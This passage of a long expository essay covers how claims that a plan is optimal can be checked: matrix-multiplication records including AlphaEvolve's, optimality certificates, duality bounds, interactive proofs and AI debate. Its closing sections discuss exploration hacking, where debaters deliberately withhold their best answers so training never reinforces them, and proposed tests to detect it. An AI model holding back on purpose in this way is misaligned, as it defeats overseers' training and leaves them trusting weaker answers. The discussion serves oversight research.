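- (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25

The middle part of the answer is 25 − 8 − 3 = 14, and the total is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. The same trick works when each "digit" is itself a long number, so one can split the numbers in half repeatedly. The work for n-digit numbers then grows like n to the power 1.585. For numbers of 1,024 digits, the school method takes 1,048,576 small multiplications and Karatsuba's method takes roughly 59,000. Anyone who knows school algebra can check the identity behind the trick in a minute or two.

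Volker Strassen did something similar for matrices in 1969. A matrix is a table of numbers, and to multiply two of them one combines the rows of the first with the columns of the second. Write the first matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second with rows (e, f) and (g, h). Their product has the entries ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg and cf + dh, which takes eight multiplications if one follows the definition. Strassen used seven:

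- p₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- p₂ = (c + d)e
- p₃ = a(f − h)
- p₄ = d(g − e)
- p₅ = (a + b)h
- p₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- p₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top right entry, for example, is p₃ + p₅ = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh. The other three entries are p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇, p₂ + p₄ and p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆, and a reader can check all four by hand. Eight multiplications had been the fewest known to suffice since mathematicians defined matrix multiplication in the nineteenth century.

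Strassen's scheme also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so it too can be repeated. For two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the school method takes 1,073,741,824 multiplications and Strassen's takes 282,475,249, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

### The record for 4 by 4 matrices

Applying Strassen's scheme twice multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In May 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to do it with 48 for matrices of complex numbers (numbers that may involve the square root of −1). The company described Strassen's algorithm as the best previously known "in this setting". If so, the record had stood for 56 years. AlphaEvolve found the new scheme indirectly, using 15 rounds of changes to improve a program that searches for such schemes.

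People soon objected that there were older schemes with 48 multiplications or fewer. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on the MaplePrimes forum, lists several. Shmuel Winograd had one with 48, and in 1970 Abraham Waksman got down to 46. These schemes rely on the entries commuting, which means that xy = yx. Winograd's trick is to calculate x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ as

(x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₂y₁.

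The two products at the end each depend on only one of the matrices, so we can calculate them once and reuse them. For 4 by 4 matrices this takes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications. But multiplying out the brackets gives y₂x₂ where we need x₂y₂. These usually differ when the entries are matrices instead of numbers, so Winograd's scheme cannot be repeated on blocks as Strassen's can.

| Scheme for 4 by 4 matrices | Multiplications | Conditions on the entries |
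|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | None |
| Strassen's, used twice (1969) | 49 | None |
| Winograd's | 48 | Must commute |
| Waksman's (1970) | 46 | Must commute and allow halving |
| Rosowski's version of Waksman's | 46 | Must commute |
| AlphaTensor's (2022) | 47 | Arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve's (2025) | 48 | Must allow halving and a square root of −1 |
| Later version without complex numbers (2025) | 48 | Must allow halving |

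Both sides had their figures right. If the claim is about multiplying two tables of complex numbers once, Waksman had refuted it 55 years earlier, because complex numbers commute. But AlphaEvolve did set a record for schemes that also work on blocks. Before the announcement, cp4space (2022) had already pointed out that the best known general scheme took 49 multiplications, while Winograd's took 48 for entries that commute. The phrase "in this setting" could mean either, and a sentence about commuting entries would have prevented most of the argument.

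Davis raised a further objection on 2 June 2025. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so the new scheme might need anywhere from 50 to 144 multiplications for ordinary numbers. Within the month, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) presented a scheme that needs only 48 and no complex numbers. Allowing complex numbers first and then removing them is like relaxing the funder's budget and then repairing the plan.

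The number of multiplications has not fallen below 48 since, but the number of other operations has. In *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) reduced the additions and other minor operations that go with the 48 multiplications from 315 to 204, for a total of 252 operations. By their figures, the best version of the 49-multiplication scheme takes 156 minor operations, or 205 operations in total, and the school method takes 64 multiplications and 48 additions, or 112. The school method is therefore the best of the three for multiplying a single pair of small tables if every operation counts equally. The 48-multiplication scheme becomes worthwhile when the entries are large blocks, because multiplying blocks takes far more operations than adding them. For tables with 1,024 rows and columns, it takes 254,803,968 multiplications,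 about 10% fewer than Strassen's method.

Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a scheme with 47 multiplications for complex matrices as an unsolved problem. There may be no such scheme, but Epoch AI considers that unlikely. A challenger submits a file with three lists of coefficients, written as exact fractions rather than decimals because the check is exact. A program then checks 4,096 equations with at most 47 terms each, which takes a computer well under a second.

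Checking takes longer when the claim covers matrices of every size, because the witness is a proof that a family of algorithms exists, and mathematicians have to check its reasoning. For very large matrices, Xataka reports that half a century of work reduced the exponent from Strassen's 2.807 to 2.371, and that an OpenAI manuscript claimed 2.25 on 2 October 2026. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts that month because of a sign error. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the same release included a method that breaks a later barrier for multiplying whole numbers, though neither method is practical yet.

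A refutation from May 2026 has had more checking. In 1946 Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In effect, he claimed that no arrangement does substantially better than a suitable square grid. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that an OpenAI model settled the question after 80 years in response to a straightforward query. The model disproved the conjecture, and independent mathematicians verified the proof, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*. In November a study in PNAS reported that another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had reproduced the result on its own in eight attempts.

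## Settling the claim without naming a better plan

An optimality claim is false if a better plan exists, and a challenger can sometimes prove that one exists without finding it. People often say that only a better plan can refute the claim, but naming one is just one way to do it, as when the selection B with C refuted the claim that A with D was the best. If the claim is true, the claimant can sometimes prove it, and then the challenger has no reason to search for a better plan.

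### Proving that a better plan exists

Suppose a scheduling problem consists of many yes-or-no decisions and 80 conditions. Each condition lists three different decisions with a wanted answer for each, and a plan meets the condition if it gives at least one of those answers. An AI system returns a plan that meets 68 conditions and says that no plan meets more.

Suppose we make every decision by tossing a coin. A condition fails only if all three tosses go against it, which happens one time in eight, so the average number of conditions met is 80 × 7/8 = 70. An average can't be higher than the highest value that goes into it, so at least one plan meets 70 or more. This refutes the system's claim without anyone having to look at another plan. The judge only has to check that there are 80 conditions and that each lists three different decisions.

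In this example, a better plan is also easy to find. Let p be the share of plans that meet more than 68 conditions. Those plans meet at most 80 and all the others meet at most 68, so 70 ≤ 80p + 68(1 − p), which means p is at least 1/6. A challenger who keeps tossing coins will therefore need at most six tries on average.

The game of Chomp offers no such shortcut. Two players take turns picking a square from a rectangular bar of chocolate and eating it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever eats the poisoned top left square loses. Suppose an AI system recommends opening on a bar with 40 rows of 60 squares by eating the whole bottom row, and says no opening is better. An opening scores 1 if it lets the first player force a win and 0 if it doesn't.

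The game has no draws, so one of the players can force a win. Suppose the second player could. She would have a winning reply to every opening, including the one that takes only the bottom right corner. But every bite removes that corner, so the first player could open with her winning reply and leave the same position. He would then win, which contradicts the assumption. The first player therefore has a winning opening on any rectangular bar with more than one square. Mathematicians call this a strategy-stealing argument.

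The same argument shows that the recommended opening loses. After it removes the bottom row, the opponent moves first on a bar with 39 rows of 60 squares and can force a win. Some other opening is therefore better, but the proof doesn't identify it, or even the reply that beats the recommended one. Winning openings are known for square bars and for bars with two rows, and computers can find them for other bars of moderate size, but a 40 by 60 bar has more than 10²⁸ possible positions.

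### Conditions that every best plan meets

If every best plan must have some property, a plan without it is not the best. For example, a selection of projects can't be the best if it leaves enough money for another worthwhile project. A plan can't be the cheapest if a cheaper step with the same effect could replace one of its steps. Fixing either fault gives a better plan. On a flat map with straight-line distances, the shortest round trip never crosses itself, because one can always replace two crossing legs with two that don't cross and are shorter in total. Anyone who sees a crossing in a drawing of a round trip can therefore reject the claim that it is the shortest without measuring anything.

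Sometimes a fault in a plan shows which way to change it but not how far. Suppose a health ministry divides its budget between two programmes, and the last million euros spent on each saves 30 lives in the first and 20 in the second. If the returns change gradually, moving some money from the second to the first will save more lives, so the division is not the best. The ministry can't work out from these two figures how much to move, and if it moves too much it could save fewer lives than before.

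A plan can pass all these tests without being the best. For example, A with D uses the whole budget, and no single swap improves it. The tests also have to suit the agreed terms. A hospital's backup generator counts against the design as an unused resource only if the yardstick leaves out breakdowns. The rule about crossings needs exact distances, because removing a crossing can make a tour slightly longer if the terms round every distance up to a whole number.

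### What the judge still lacks

The judge learns from the coin-tossing argument that the claim is false and that the best plan meets at least 70 conditions. She can ask the claimant to keep looking, and she has reason to trust its next claim less. But she doesn't have a plan that meets 70 conditions, and she doesn't know whether the best plan meets 70 or 80. If she needs a schedule tomorrow, she may still have to use the one that meets 68.

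The argument refutes the claim that the plan is the best possible. It doesn't refute the claim that the plan is the best known, because perhaps nobody has written down a better one, or the claim that it is the best this system can find. If the claim is that no improvement is worth the effort of finding it, the judge has learned something about the improvement's size but not about the effort required. The result also depends on the agreed margin. If the two sides had agreed on a margin of 2, a rival would have to meet more than 70 conditions, and the averaging argument guarantees only 70.

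### A price that limits every plan

The judge can also ask the claimant to prove its claim. The claimant then needs a bound, a proven limit on how well any option can score. One way to get a bound for the four projects is to charge each project 4.8 per unit of budget it uses.

| Project | Worth | Charge at 4.8 per unit | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 28.8 | 1.2 |
| B | 24 | 24.0 | 0 |
| C | 23 | 24.0 | −1.0 |
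| D | 16 | 19.2 | −3.2 |

A selection's worth is the sum of its charges plus the sum of what is left over. Any selection within the 10-unit limit has charges of at most 48. Only A has anything left over, which adds at most 1.2. Such a selection can therefore be worth at most 48 + 1.2 = 49.2, and since worths are whole numbers, at most 49.

In general, let project i have worth wᵢ and cost cᵢ, let C be the budget and let λ be a price of zero or more. Then for every affordable selection y,

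v(y) ≤ λC + the sum, over all projects, of max(0, wᵢ − λcᵢ).

This is an example of weak duality. The inequality holds for any such price, so the judge doesn't need to know how the claimant chose it. A price of 4 gives 40 + 6 + 4 + 3 = 53, and a price of 5 gives 50. If a dishonest or careless claimant picks a bad price, the bound is weaker but still true.

No single price gives a bound below 49.2, because the argument about charges would still apply if the funder could buy parts of projects. She could then buy A and four fifths of B for 6 + 4 = 10, and they would be worth 30 + 19.2 = 49.2.

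The gap between the plan's score and the bound is 3 for A with D and 2 for B with C, so the judge can't tell from this bound whether either plan is the best. But no rival can beat A with D by more than 3, so she could accept the claim without any search if the two sides had agreed on a margin of 3.

### Closing the gap by splitting the cases

The claimant can close the gap by considering separately the selections that include A and those that don't.

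- With A, only D still fits, so the best selection is worth 46.
- Without A, a price of 4.6 works better. It leaves 1 for B, 0 for C and −2.4 for D, so the bound is 46 + 1 = 47.

Every selection falls under one of these two cases, so none is worth more than 47. B with C is worth exactly 47 and is therefore the best. The plan, the split and the two bounds form a certificate of optimality, a proof that no option beats the plan. The judge can check it without going through all sixteen selections.

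The same method can't prove the false claim that A with D is the best selection, but trying it still helps the challenger. The bound for selections with A is 46, so any selection better than A with D must leave A out.

This method is called branch and bound. When the bound for a case is still above the plan's score, the claimant splits that case again, for example by whether the selection includes B. In the worst case the proof becomes as long as a list of every option, but good bounds can make it far shorter because one bound can rule out millions of options.

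### Certificates for large problems

The same ideas work for round trips, with weights attached to facts that hold for every tour. For example, a tour must cross the boundary around any group of cities at least twice, unless the group contains all of them. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) traces the method to a 1954 study in which Dantzig and colleagues found the best tour of 49 cities in the United States. The study's weights gave a lower bound equal to the tour's length, and a reader could check the proof by hand.

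The proof for 85,900 cities is much longer. A search program called LKH had found a tour of length 142,382,641 before anyone proved it was the shortest. The prices alone gave a lower bound of about 142,381,678, less than 0.001% below the tour's length. Closing the remaining gap of 963 required splitting the problem into cases. In every final case the lower bound was above 142,382,640, and the distances are whole numbers, so no tour can be shorter than the one LKH found.

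Solving the problem took over 136 years of processor time. The certificate is 32.2 megabytes, or 8.1 compressed. The authors checked it on one computer in about 569 hours, which is more than three weeks but roughly a two-thousandth of the solving time.

Checking the bounds in all the final cases took only 70 seconds. The checking program spent nearly all the remaining time proving 826 of the facts about tours that the proof relies on. The solver had found these facts itself and they matched no known type, so the program had to prove each one by solving a smaller tour problem. Applegate and colleagues could have made the check faster by storing more of these proofs, but the file would have been much larger.

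They also limited what the reader has to trust. The software that calculates the prices rounds its numbers, and rounded prices may not quite give a valid bound. The checking program corrects the prices, which usually lowers the bound slightly, and then uses exact arithmetic. It has 6,646 lines of code and does not include the software that found the prices. An AI system that claims to have the best plan could submit such a file, and the judge could check it without trusting the system.

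Classical planning is more general than the problem of finding tours. It covers any task in which a planner must get from a known starting state to a goal through actions with known effects and costs. Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023), in *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, set out to certify, for any such task, that a plan has the lowest total cost. Until then, organisers of planning competitions had relied on special solvers and on handwritten proofs for particular problems.

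Their first method adds a cost limit just below the cost of the claimed plan, then proves that no plan can reach the goal within that limit. This can be far more work than finding the plan. In their example, a planner has to turn on n lights with n switches. A standard algorithm with a good estimate of the remaining cost finds the best plan after examining n states, but has to examine 2ⁿ − 1 − n states to prove that the limited task is impossible. With 20 lights, it examines 20 states to find the plan and 1,048,555 to prove that no plan costs less.

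The second method keeps the planner's reasoning and records a lower bound on the cost of reaching the goal from each set of states. Suppose a state allows two actions. One costs 6 and leads to a state from which reaching the goal costs at least 2 more. The other costs 4 and leads to a state from which reaching the goal costs at least 5 more. Reaching the goal from the original state then costs at least 8, the smaller of 6 + 2 and 4 + 5. Mugdan and her co-authors verified every certificate in their experiments and judged that checking "comes with a cost, but is still practically feasible".

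Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, point out that this second method does not suit some common planning techniques. Their own certificates describe a property that links each state to the cost of reaching it. They prove that the property holds at the start, that no action can break it, and that it fails for any goal state reached at less than the claimed cost. For the lights, if each switch costs 1, the property could be "the number of lights on is no more than the cost so far". Both numbers start at 0, and each switch adds 1 to both. Having 20 lights on at a cost of 19 would break the property, so this proves that no plan costs less than 20 without going through the million states.

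A planner can write such a certificate while it searches. Dold and colleagues show how to do this for A*, a standard search algorithm, and describe the extra work as modest. They require this work to grow no faster than a fixed power of the planner's running time, which rules out a repeat of the problem with the lights, though a planner could still become noticeably slower. They conjecture that the approach covers a wide range of planners. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, a later entry in an archive of computer-checked proofs, translates the paper's results into a form that a proof-checking program can verify. Its author used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash with frequent guidance for the first part, and Claude Fable 5 with little guidance for the rest.

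A certificate proves the claim only for the option set and yardstick as written. If the task description leaves out an action the hospital could take, the hospital may still have a better plan even though the proof is correct. Mugdan and colleagues found a smaller version of this problem in their first method. The certificate doesn't cover the step that adds the cost limit, so the checker would not detect a mistake in that step.

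### When a proof has to cover every option separately

A true claim is not guaranteed to have a short certificate. If every such claim had one, NP and coNP would be the same class, which researchers doubt. But we can at least try to shorten the proof with the methods above, because they use formulas for cost and worth. They can't be used with black-box judgement, which has no formula.

If nothing is known to connect the scores of N plans, a judge has to ask the person about all N to rule out accepting a false claim that plan x is the best. Suppose x is the best, and the judge accepts the claimant's proof without asking about plan y. A second person could agree with the first about every other plan but prefer y to x. The claimant could give the judge the same proof for this second person, and she would ask the same questions, hear the same answers and accept the claim, even though it would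 now be false.

Choosing the questions at random helps very little. If the judge asks about at most k plans, there is always some plan that she has at most a k/N chance of asking about. With forty projects and a million questions, that is less than one in a million. She gains nothing by questioning the claimant further, since it can go on answering as though it were dealing with the first person. (A rival debater could simply name y, and then she would need to ask only about x and y.)

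### Questioning a single claimant

Conversation helps when there is a formula. In an interactive proof of an optimality claim, the claimant is a powerful but untrusted prover who tries to convince a weak verifier, the judge, who can ask questions chosen at random. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement, and a dishonest one will almost always fail to convince the verifier of a false statement.

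The four projects show how this works. The claimant says that no affordable selection is worth more than 46. Let a be 1 if the funder buys A and 0 if she doesn't, and define b, c and d in the same way. The formula

f = (1 − a) × b × c × (1 − d)

equals 1 for B with C and 0 for the other fifteen selections. Adding it up over all sixteen gives the number of selections that beat 46, which is 1, while the claimant says it is 0. (The judge wouldn't have this short formula, since it gives away the answer. She would build a longer one from the costs and worths, writing "and" as multiplication and "not a" as 1 − a.)

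1. The judge asks the claimant to leave a open and add up f over the other three letters. The true answer is 1 − a. Its values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 1, but the claimant needs a total of 0, so it has to give a different line. Suppose it answers 0 for every a.
2. The judge draws a random number for a, say 7. The true value is now −6, but the claimant is committed to 0. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the lie could have become true only if she had happened to draw that one number.
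3. They do the same for b, c and d, and the judge draws 3, 5 and 2. The claimant ends up committed to a value for f at these four numbers, say 0 again.
4. The judge calculates f herself and gets (1 − 7) × 3 × 5 × (1 − 2) = 90. The claimant has lied.

If she draws each number from a million possibilities, the claimant has at most a four in a million chance of escaping detection, whatever lies it tells. Forty projects would take forty rounds instead of a trillion checks. The longer formula produces curves instead of lines, and two curves can meet in more places, but the chance of escape stays small if she draws from a large enough range.

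The last step works only if the judge can get the value of f at a = 7. She can calculate it if she has a formula. But if she has to ask a person who compares plans, that person can evaluate a plan with project A or without it, but not a plan in which a is 7.

Complexity theorists call a black box of this kind an oracle, and a result "relativises" if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same oracle. The result about interactive proofs doesn't relativise. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow recounts how he and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle in 1986 for which some true "for all" statements, of the kind found in coNP, have no interactive proof. They published it in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?* (1988) and conjectured that such statements also have no interactive proofs when there is no oracle. In 1989 Fortnow and three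 colleagues proved the conjecture wrong, with a method like the one above. The oracle result remained true, so their proof had to use something that an oracle doesn't provide, which Fortnow argues was the algebra.

Goldreich (2003) summarises a 1994 paper proving that interactive proofs fail in the same way for an oracle whose answers are random, so the failure isn't limited to oracles built by hand. These results show that a protocol needs to use some knowledge of how the person judges. They don't prove that people can never question a single AI system efficiently, because a person's judgement is presumably not random.

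### What a single prover can still prove

Debate avoids this problem by using a second AI system. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out that the two systems may be unevenly matched and may both be untruthful, so they look for cases in which one prover is enough. No such method can work for every computation that uses an oracle, because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, ruled that out for a standard kind of short proof with a random oracle. Chen and colleagues explain that if the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check all of them.

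They therefore start with computations whose result stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. The prover lists every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the verifier a short code that prevents the prover from changing the list later. It then proves that the list leads to the stated result. The verifier picks some entries at random and puts those questions to the oracle herself. If up to 1% of the answers can be wrong without changing the result, then a false result means that more than 1% of the entries are wrong, and 300 random checks will find at least one of them about 95% of the time, however long the list is.

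This version assumes that the prover lacks the computing power to break the code. Chen and colleagues also give a version that holds against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it takes more rounds, and more questions if some of them depend on earlier answers.

A claim to be the best is too fragile for this method, because a single wrong answer among N can hide the only better plan, and the number of checks goes back up to about N. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations more tolerant of errors by asking several people and taking the majority view. That protects against one person's slip but doesn't help much here. If ten people judge each plan, a dishonest claimant has to misreport only about five of the 10N answers, or one in 2N, to hide the better plan. The paper's opening example, a long contract in which every passage has to be correct, has the same difficulty. The method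 does suit weaker claims, such as that at most 1% of the plans are better than x.

Their other method works for any computation, whether or not it tolerates errors, if the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree (a formula with only small powers). The verifier can then ask for a value at a = 7, and needs to ask the oracle only one question. A person's judgement would fit if, for example, she valued a plan at the sum of what she thought each part was worth, but one would first have to establish that she does. A database can always be extended to such a polynomial, but someone the judge trusts has to calculate the extended values, which generally means going through the whole database. Chen and colleagues see this as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could imitate.

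### Which plans have usable bounds

For policies, bounds are most useful when costs and benefits can be added up and people accept the figures, as in timetables, deliveries and the division of a budget. The price argument then applies directly. Physics can provide bounds too. Suppose the hospital must be able to run at 500 kilowatts for 72 hours, which takes 36,000 kilowatt-hours. If a litre of diesel holds 10 kilowatt-hours and no generator on the market turns more than 45% of that into electricity, every diesel design needs at least 36,000 / 4.5 = 8,000 litres. If a system proposes a design that needs 8,200 litres, another diesel design could save at most 200, and the engineer can check this without drawing one. But the bound covers only fuel and depends on the 45% limit. A bound calculated from forecasts is likewise only as good as the forecasts. If a policy is judged by someone's overall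 opinion of it, there is usually no useful bound.

Claims about neural-network architectures are much harder to prove. No formula predicts how well a design will do after training, so each one has to be trained and tested. In the Parameter Golf contest, the only certain lower limit on bits per byte was zero, which doesn't help determine whether a score of 1.058 could be beaten. One could train every design in a small set, but even ten choices with four settings each make 1,048,576 designs, which would take one machine about 20 years at ten minutes per design. The result would cover only those designs, and random variation in training could still change the order of the best ones. Parts of an architecture can have exact bounds, however. Winograd proved in 1971 that multiplying 2 by 2 matrices requires at least seven multiplications, the number Strassen's method uses.

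Nobody has a general way to bound the chance that a proof strategy will solve an open problem, but we can sometimes show that the chance is zero. Fortnow describes how Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle in 1975 for which P equals NP and another for which they differ. An argument that works with every oracle would give the same answer for both, so no such argument can settle the question. If an AI system recommends a strategy that uses only such arguments as the best way to settle P versus NP, the judge can reject the claim without knowing a better strategy, as long as some other strategy has at least a small chance of success.

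## Having two debaters propose rival plans

When nobody can prove a useful bound, someone has to search for a better plan, and the judge usually can't. AI debate gives this search to a second AI system and rewards it for winning. The method's success depends on the rules of the debate and on whether both systems offer the best plans they can find.

### Alaska, Bali and Hawaii

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with the question of where to go on vacation. If a traveller hears only "Alaska", she can't tell whether there is a better answer. So two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue in front of her.

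1. Alice names Alaska.
2. Bob names Bali. It sounds warmer, so he would win if the debate stopped here.
3. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali.
4. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

The traveller can't end the debate just because she feels sure. When Bob names Bali, she may prefer it because she has forgotten about the passport. Alice's objection may then make her prefer Alaska, if she has never heard of the expedited service. The debate continues until one debater no longer expects to change the traveller's mind and resigns.

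Suppose Alice had answered "Bali" by switching to Hawaii. Under the rules she would lose, even though Hawaii is warm and an American needs no passport to go there. She had proposed Alaska, and Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule would be unnatural in a discussion between people, who learn from each other as they talk. But the ban on switching keeps the debate short by limiting it to a single line of argument. It also gives Alice a reason to open with Hawaii the next time.

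The traveller learns from Bob's win only that Alaska was not the best choice. If she books Bali, she is relying on a plan that nobody has challenged, and Hawaii may well be better. She could make Bali the next claim and run another debate. Irving and colleagues instead propose training the agents on many debates and then asking only for their opening answers.

### Why two moves can be enough

They say that if the judge can rank any two destinations, perfect play in a two-move debate finds the best one. If Alice's plan x is not a best plan, Bob names an available plan y with v(y) > v(x) and wins. If x is a best plan, Bob has no such reply. The proof needs all of the following.

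- The option set contains a best plan. If people can always improve a plan by a little more, Bob always wins.
- The judge ranks every pair correctly and can tell whether Bob's plan is available.
- Her rankings don't run in a circle. If she prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali and Alaska to Hawaii, Bob has a winning reply to each of the three.
- Alice can find a best plan, and Bob can find a better one whenever it exists.
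- Both play to win.
- Alice wins ties.

The vacation example does not meet one of these conditions. The traveller ranks Bali above Alaska before considering her passport, so she needs two more moves to rank them properly.

### Debaters who cannot find everything

Real debaters can find only some of the plans. If Alice proposes the best plan she can find and Bob replies with the best he can find, the judge ends up with the better of the two, which may be far from the best available. For example, if both debaters choose among the funder's four projects in order of worth per unit of cost, they will both propose A with D and miss B with C.

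The result can even be worse than the best plan either debater can find. If Alice could find a plan worth 60 but knows that Bob can't get past 50, she can win with a plan worth 50. Using two copies of one model largely removes that gap in ability, but the copies are likely to overlook the same plans.

The judge can't infer how good the plans are from Alice's win rate, either. Suppose each debater draws 1,000 plans at random from the same large pool and submits the best of them. Leaving ties aside, each debater wins half the time, whether the plans in the pool are excellent or poor. If one plan in a million is far better than the rest, the chance that at least one debater draws such a plan is about 0.2%.

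### Submitting plans in turn or at once

If Bob sees Alice's plan before he submits his own, he can start his search from it. That helps expose plans that are easy to improve, so Alice has to look for those improvements herself before she submits. But it also encourages Bob to search only near her plan. In the funder's example he would find nothing better there, because the better selection shares no project with hers.

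If both debaters submit at once, neither can build on the other's work, and each does best by submitting the best plan it has. The judge gets the results of two separate searches, but nobody has tried to improve Alice's plan. A contest could combine the two methods by having both debaters submit sealed plans, then letting each make one improvement to either plan once they are opened.

The order of the arguments can also affect the judge. An earlier experiment had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second, so Carro, Mester and colleagues had debaters write each round of arguments simultaneously in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They also ran every debate with the order of the arguments swapped.

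### Copying and margins

The two-move rules let Bob copy Alice's plan and change one detail. Suppose her design for the hospital's power supply costs €2,000,000, and Bob submits the same design with cables from a supplier who charges €200 less. He has refuted the claim that no design is cheaper, but the hospital has gained almost nothing. The harm to training is worse, because Alice loses just as she would have with a design that cost twice as much. She can no longer learn from her losses which designs are good, and Bob learns to look for trivial savings.

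A ban on copying would need a rule for how different a rival has to be. It could also exclude valuable refutations, such as the same design without a generator that the hospital doesn't need. A margin works better because it depends only on how much the rival gains, however similar the plans are. If Bob has to save more than €20,000, the saving on cables is too small to count, but removing the generator saves enough.

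A margin lets Alice win with a plan that is not the best. Let v* be the score of the best plan and m the margin. Bob's strongest reply scores v*, and it wins only if v* > v(x) + m. Alice is therefore certain to win whenever her plan is within m of the best, and she has no reason to improve it further. For the four projects, a margin of 1 is enough to protect A with D from B with C. Margins also add up across claims. If the hospital divides the work into 50 contracts and allows a margin of €20,000 on each, it could pay €1,000,000 too much without losing any debate.

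A judge who can only rank plans can still apply a margin if cost is one of the criteria. She asks whether she would still prefer Bob's design if Alice's were €20,000 cheaper.

The reward could also depend on the size of the win, with Bob gaining v(y) − v(x) and Alice losing the same amount. Against a perfect Bob, Alice then loses v* − v(x), so every improvement to her opening plan reduces her loss, and Bob gains very little by finding cheaper cables. But the judge must then decide how much better one plan is, which is harder than deciding which is better.

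### Ties and agreement

The rule for ties matters because Bob can always force a tie by copying Alice's plan. The table shows what Alice gets under each rule, assuming the judge makes no mistakes and Bob finds a better plan whenever there is one.

| Who gets a tie | Alice's result with a best plan | Alice's result with a worse plan |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Win | Loss |
| Bob | Loss, because Bob copies her plan | Loss |
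| Half each | Half a win | Loss |

If Bob wins ties, there is no reason to find the best plan. Awarding ties to Alice fits the meaning of the claim, since an equally good plan does not refute it.

Giving each debater half a win when they agree still has an advantage. If agreeing with Alice counts as a loss, Bob might as well propose a plan he knows to be worse and hope to mislead the judge. If agreeing earns him half a win, he gains by bluffing only when he has a better than even chance of fooling the judge. When he does have a better plan, he still gains by proposing it, as long as the judge is more likely than not to recognise that it is better.

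The original debate rules allow both agents to give the same answer. This seems right for a claim that a plan is the best available, because otherwise Bob would have to defend a worse plan every time Alice was correct. But agreement between two copies of one model is weak evidence that no better plan exists, as shown by the two debaters who both chose A with D.

### When both debaters hold back

So far the debaters have offered the best plans they know. The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, describes a failure called exploration hacking, in which a debater withholds its best answer so that training never reinforces it. Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat answers that a judge scored highly, so it can't reinforce an answer the system never gives.

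Suppose both of the hospital's debaters know a design that would save €300,000, but neither proposes it. Alice submits a mediocre design, Bob offers nothing better, and the judge correctly rules that Alice's is the better of the two. Bob would win the debate by naming the cheaper design, but that reward only affects his training if he occasionally names it. If he did so in one debate out of a thousand, a million debates would give training about 1,000 examples to reinforce, but if he did so in one out of a billion, the chance of even one example would be about 0.1%.

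A second copy offers little protection here because it probably has the same reasons to hold back. The outcome also looks like successful training, since the same design keeps winning and more training changes little.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the main obstacle to showing that debaters have learned to play well. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, in this case an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. The paper's argument needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the models are not missing high rewards from strategies they haven't tried. One attraction of this approach is that it doesn't require defining scheming or identifying the model's goals, because it is enough to show that no untried strategy would earn the model much more reward.

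For rival plans, such a guarantee would mean that the debaters aren't withholding a much better plan. A better plan could still exist, because even sincere debaters can miss one.

Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee, but they list some early ideas. One is to sample a trusted model many times and keep its best answer, which sets a minimum the debaters should reach. If the best of 1,000 designs from the trusted model is cheaper than the debaters' design, something has gone wrong. If it isn't, the debaters may still be holding back, since the trusted model is probably weaker than they are.

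Another test is to keep training Bob while leaving Alice unchanged. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. With rival plans, however, the test would miss a design that both debaters were withholding, because Alice's reward still wouldn't fall. The list also includes predicting how much a model would gain from further exploration, and studying models that researchers have deliberately trained to hold back. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that new methods for examining a model's internals will be necessary.

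The UK AI Security Institute asks for a protocol that prevents exploration hacking and a proof that it works. It suggests that the protocol might let debaters propose extensions to solutions that are correct but not maximal. For example, if Alice proposes project A alone, worth 30, her plan is within the budget but leaves room for D. Bob could earn a reward just by adding D, so holding back part of a plan would give the opponent an easy win.

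If extending a plan only means adding to it, however, extensions can't improve on A with D. No other project fits, and switching to B with C would mean dropping both A and D. The suggestion also conflicts with using a margin, since a margin large enough to rule out Bob's cheaper cables would rule out many small extensions. Two copies that refuse to propose good plans might also refuse to extend bad ones.

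### What later protocols can promise

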